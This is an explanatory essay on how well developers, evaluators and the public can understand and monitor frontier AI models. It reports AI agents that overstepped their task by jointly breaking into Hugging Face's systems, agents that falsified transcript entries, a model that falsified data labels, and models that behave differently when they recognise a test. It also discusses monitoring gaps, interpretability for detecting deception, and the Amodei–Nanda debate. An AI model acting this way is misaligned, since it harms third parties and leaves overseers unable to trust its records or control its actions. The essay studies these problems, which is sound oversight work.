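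OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while for Astra it caught 40. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 60%, Astra misbehaved about 67 times. The detection rate would have to fall to 40% for Astra to have misbehaved as often as Sol, so Astra may well be better aligned, but perhaps by less than the number of flags suggests.

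Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were concerned about Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that repeats some of the network's internal steps. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### What records show after an incident

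In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, including one from the research group Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what they could reconstruct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

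The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them work out the order of events and how the agents divided the work. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The written reasoning showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned task, and that some of their behaviour came from a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. A list of actions could not have shown this. But this account of their motives is only as reliable as the written reasoning, so METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have a particular purpose.

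The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was too narrow. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete these were, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

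Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out more successful tampering. METR had no independent copy of the agents' reasoning to compare with the transcripts, whereas the NTSB's Tempe investigation could check Uber's record of the car's movements against Volvo's.

The researchers also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They could read what an agent did, but they couldn't change one instruction and see whether the same model behaved differently. Restricting a dangerous model is understandable, but it prevents the best test of any explanation of what happened.

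The researchers also needed help understanding the records, almost as much as they needed an explanation of the agents. Most transcripts were extremely long, and an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI. The researchers relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. These copies made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

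The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine this too, along with whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Developers, evaluators, regulators and users

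These documents also show how much less people can find out once they are outside the company:

| Audience | What they get | What it helps them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its internal activity and its full written reasoning | What to fix, and whether to release it |
| Outside evaluator | Temporary access, sometimes including written reasoning | Whether the developer's claims hold up in a few tests |
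| Regulator | Documents describing the company's safety practices | Whether those practices meet legal requirements |
| Ordinary user | A short public summary and the model's answers | Whether to use the model, and how far to trust it |

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't make the more useful comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. An evaluator with permanent access to every recent model could have learned much more in the same three days.

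OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May, explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator needs this to check compliance, but describing how a company tests its models doesn't explain any model's behaviour.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses the company's technical assessments into "accessible highlights" for general readers. The entry for Claude Opus 4.7 covers what the model is for, where people can use it and when it came out. This may be enough for someone choosing a model. But if the model gave her a strange answer about her medication, neither the entry nor a much longer description of the model's features would help her find out why.

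Readers of METR's public report saw less of the agents' reasoning than the investigators did. METR quoted more than 100 passages in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for commercial reasons, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

### From finding a fault to showing that a model is safe

The developer's internal analysis is most convincing when it is used for debugging. If weakening a feature makes a model misbehave, engineers have a lead. They can change the training and test the model again, and if the lead is wrong, they have mostly lost time.

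One suspicious feature can be enough for developers to start repairing a model, but a claim that the model is safe needs evidence about problems nobody has found. A search that finds no suspicious features supports that claim only if it would probably have found any that mattered.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. For a developer, this is excellent evidence that something improved. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The usual calculation (3 ÷ 20,000) gives 95% confidence that the true rate in such runs is below 0.015%.

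That applies only to runs like those, so it falls short of a safety claim. If Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, its rate of misbehaviour could be higher in real use, and no number of extra test runs would reveal this. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A few days after release, OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card, stating that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

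*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic. It argues that monitoring misses reasoning the model never writes down, that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that models from the same family do much of the evaluating and may share its blind spots. The critique claims that Anthropic is more confident about some conclusions than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

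### Amodei and Nanda on how much interpretability can do

Amodei thinks better interpretability could eventually close this gap. He compares the aim to a medical scan of a model, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He argues that developers can't rely on a model's behaviour to detect deception, since a deceptive model would try to look honest. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

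In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so it might come before interpretability was ready. Anthropic therefore set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei describes one exercise as evidence of progress. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several did, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help people who already know there is a flaw to find, but not how often they would miss one that arose by accident. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability, since he says Anthropic hopes it will give the company an advantage over competitors.

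Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, replies that interpretability has problems as serious as those of behavioural tests. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team but wrote in a personal capacity, and he used to hold the view he criticises. One problem is that a network can store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. He doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable checks on AI systems far more capable than people.

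Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. He says it should make the whole set more reliable but is not enough by itself. The benefit depends on whether it catches problems that the other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of serious problems and an internal analysis misses 40%. If their failures are independent, using both would miss only 8%. If the internal analysis misses every problem that the tests miss, using both would still miss 20%.

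Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest, mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei doesn't quite claim interpretability is the only reliable route, and Amodei wants to use it alongside other methods. Anthropic's practice so far looks more like Nanda's description. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) used Anthropic's work on test awareness as an example of a simple technique, activation steering, proving more useful than complicated ones. His team had stopped trying to understand whole models and turned to problems on which it could measure progress.

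Part of Nanda's case has since weakened. He suggested that reading a model's written reasoning was an easier way to make early powerful systems safer. A reader replied that future models might reason in ways people couldn't observe. Astra hasn't gone that far, but its reasoning is shorter and less informative, which makes the reply more persuasive and gives developers another reason to study what happens inside the model.

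### The missing threshold

In the statements described above, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how much of a model developers must understand before they release it. Anthropic doesn't define "reliably" or "most" in its 2027 goal, which is a research aim, not a condition of release. *All the lab’s AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to make an "affirmative case" that the developer has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. That is a standard for risk, which a company might try to meet with very little interpretability.

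In 2025, Amodei opposed making scans of models compulsory because the methods were too new for a law to specify what companies should do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies, but a company could comply by disclosing that it understood almost nothing about its model.

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested a rough figure: picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help us muddle through, if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this could mean missing about 19% of the concepts overall (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), if researchers picked up nothing in the remaining time. The figure also counts all concepts equally, though a plan to deceive someone matters much more than the name of a bridge.

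OpenAI comes closest to promising a minimum level of monitoring. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gives no figure for the limit. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

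Such a standard would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score. Astra did almost as well as Sol on several tests when both wrote out long reasoning, but much worse at medium reasoning effort, where its reasoning was far shorter. If a company could choose the length of the reasoning, it could therefore make the same model pass or fail.
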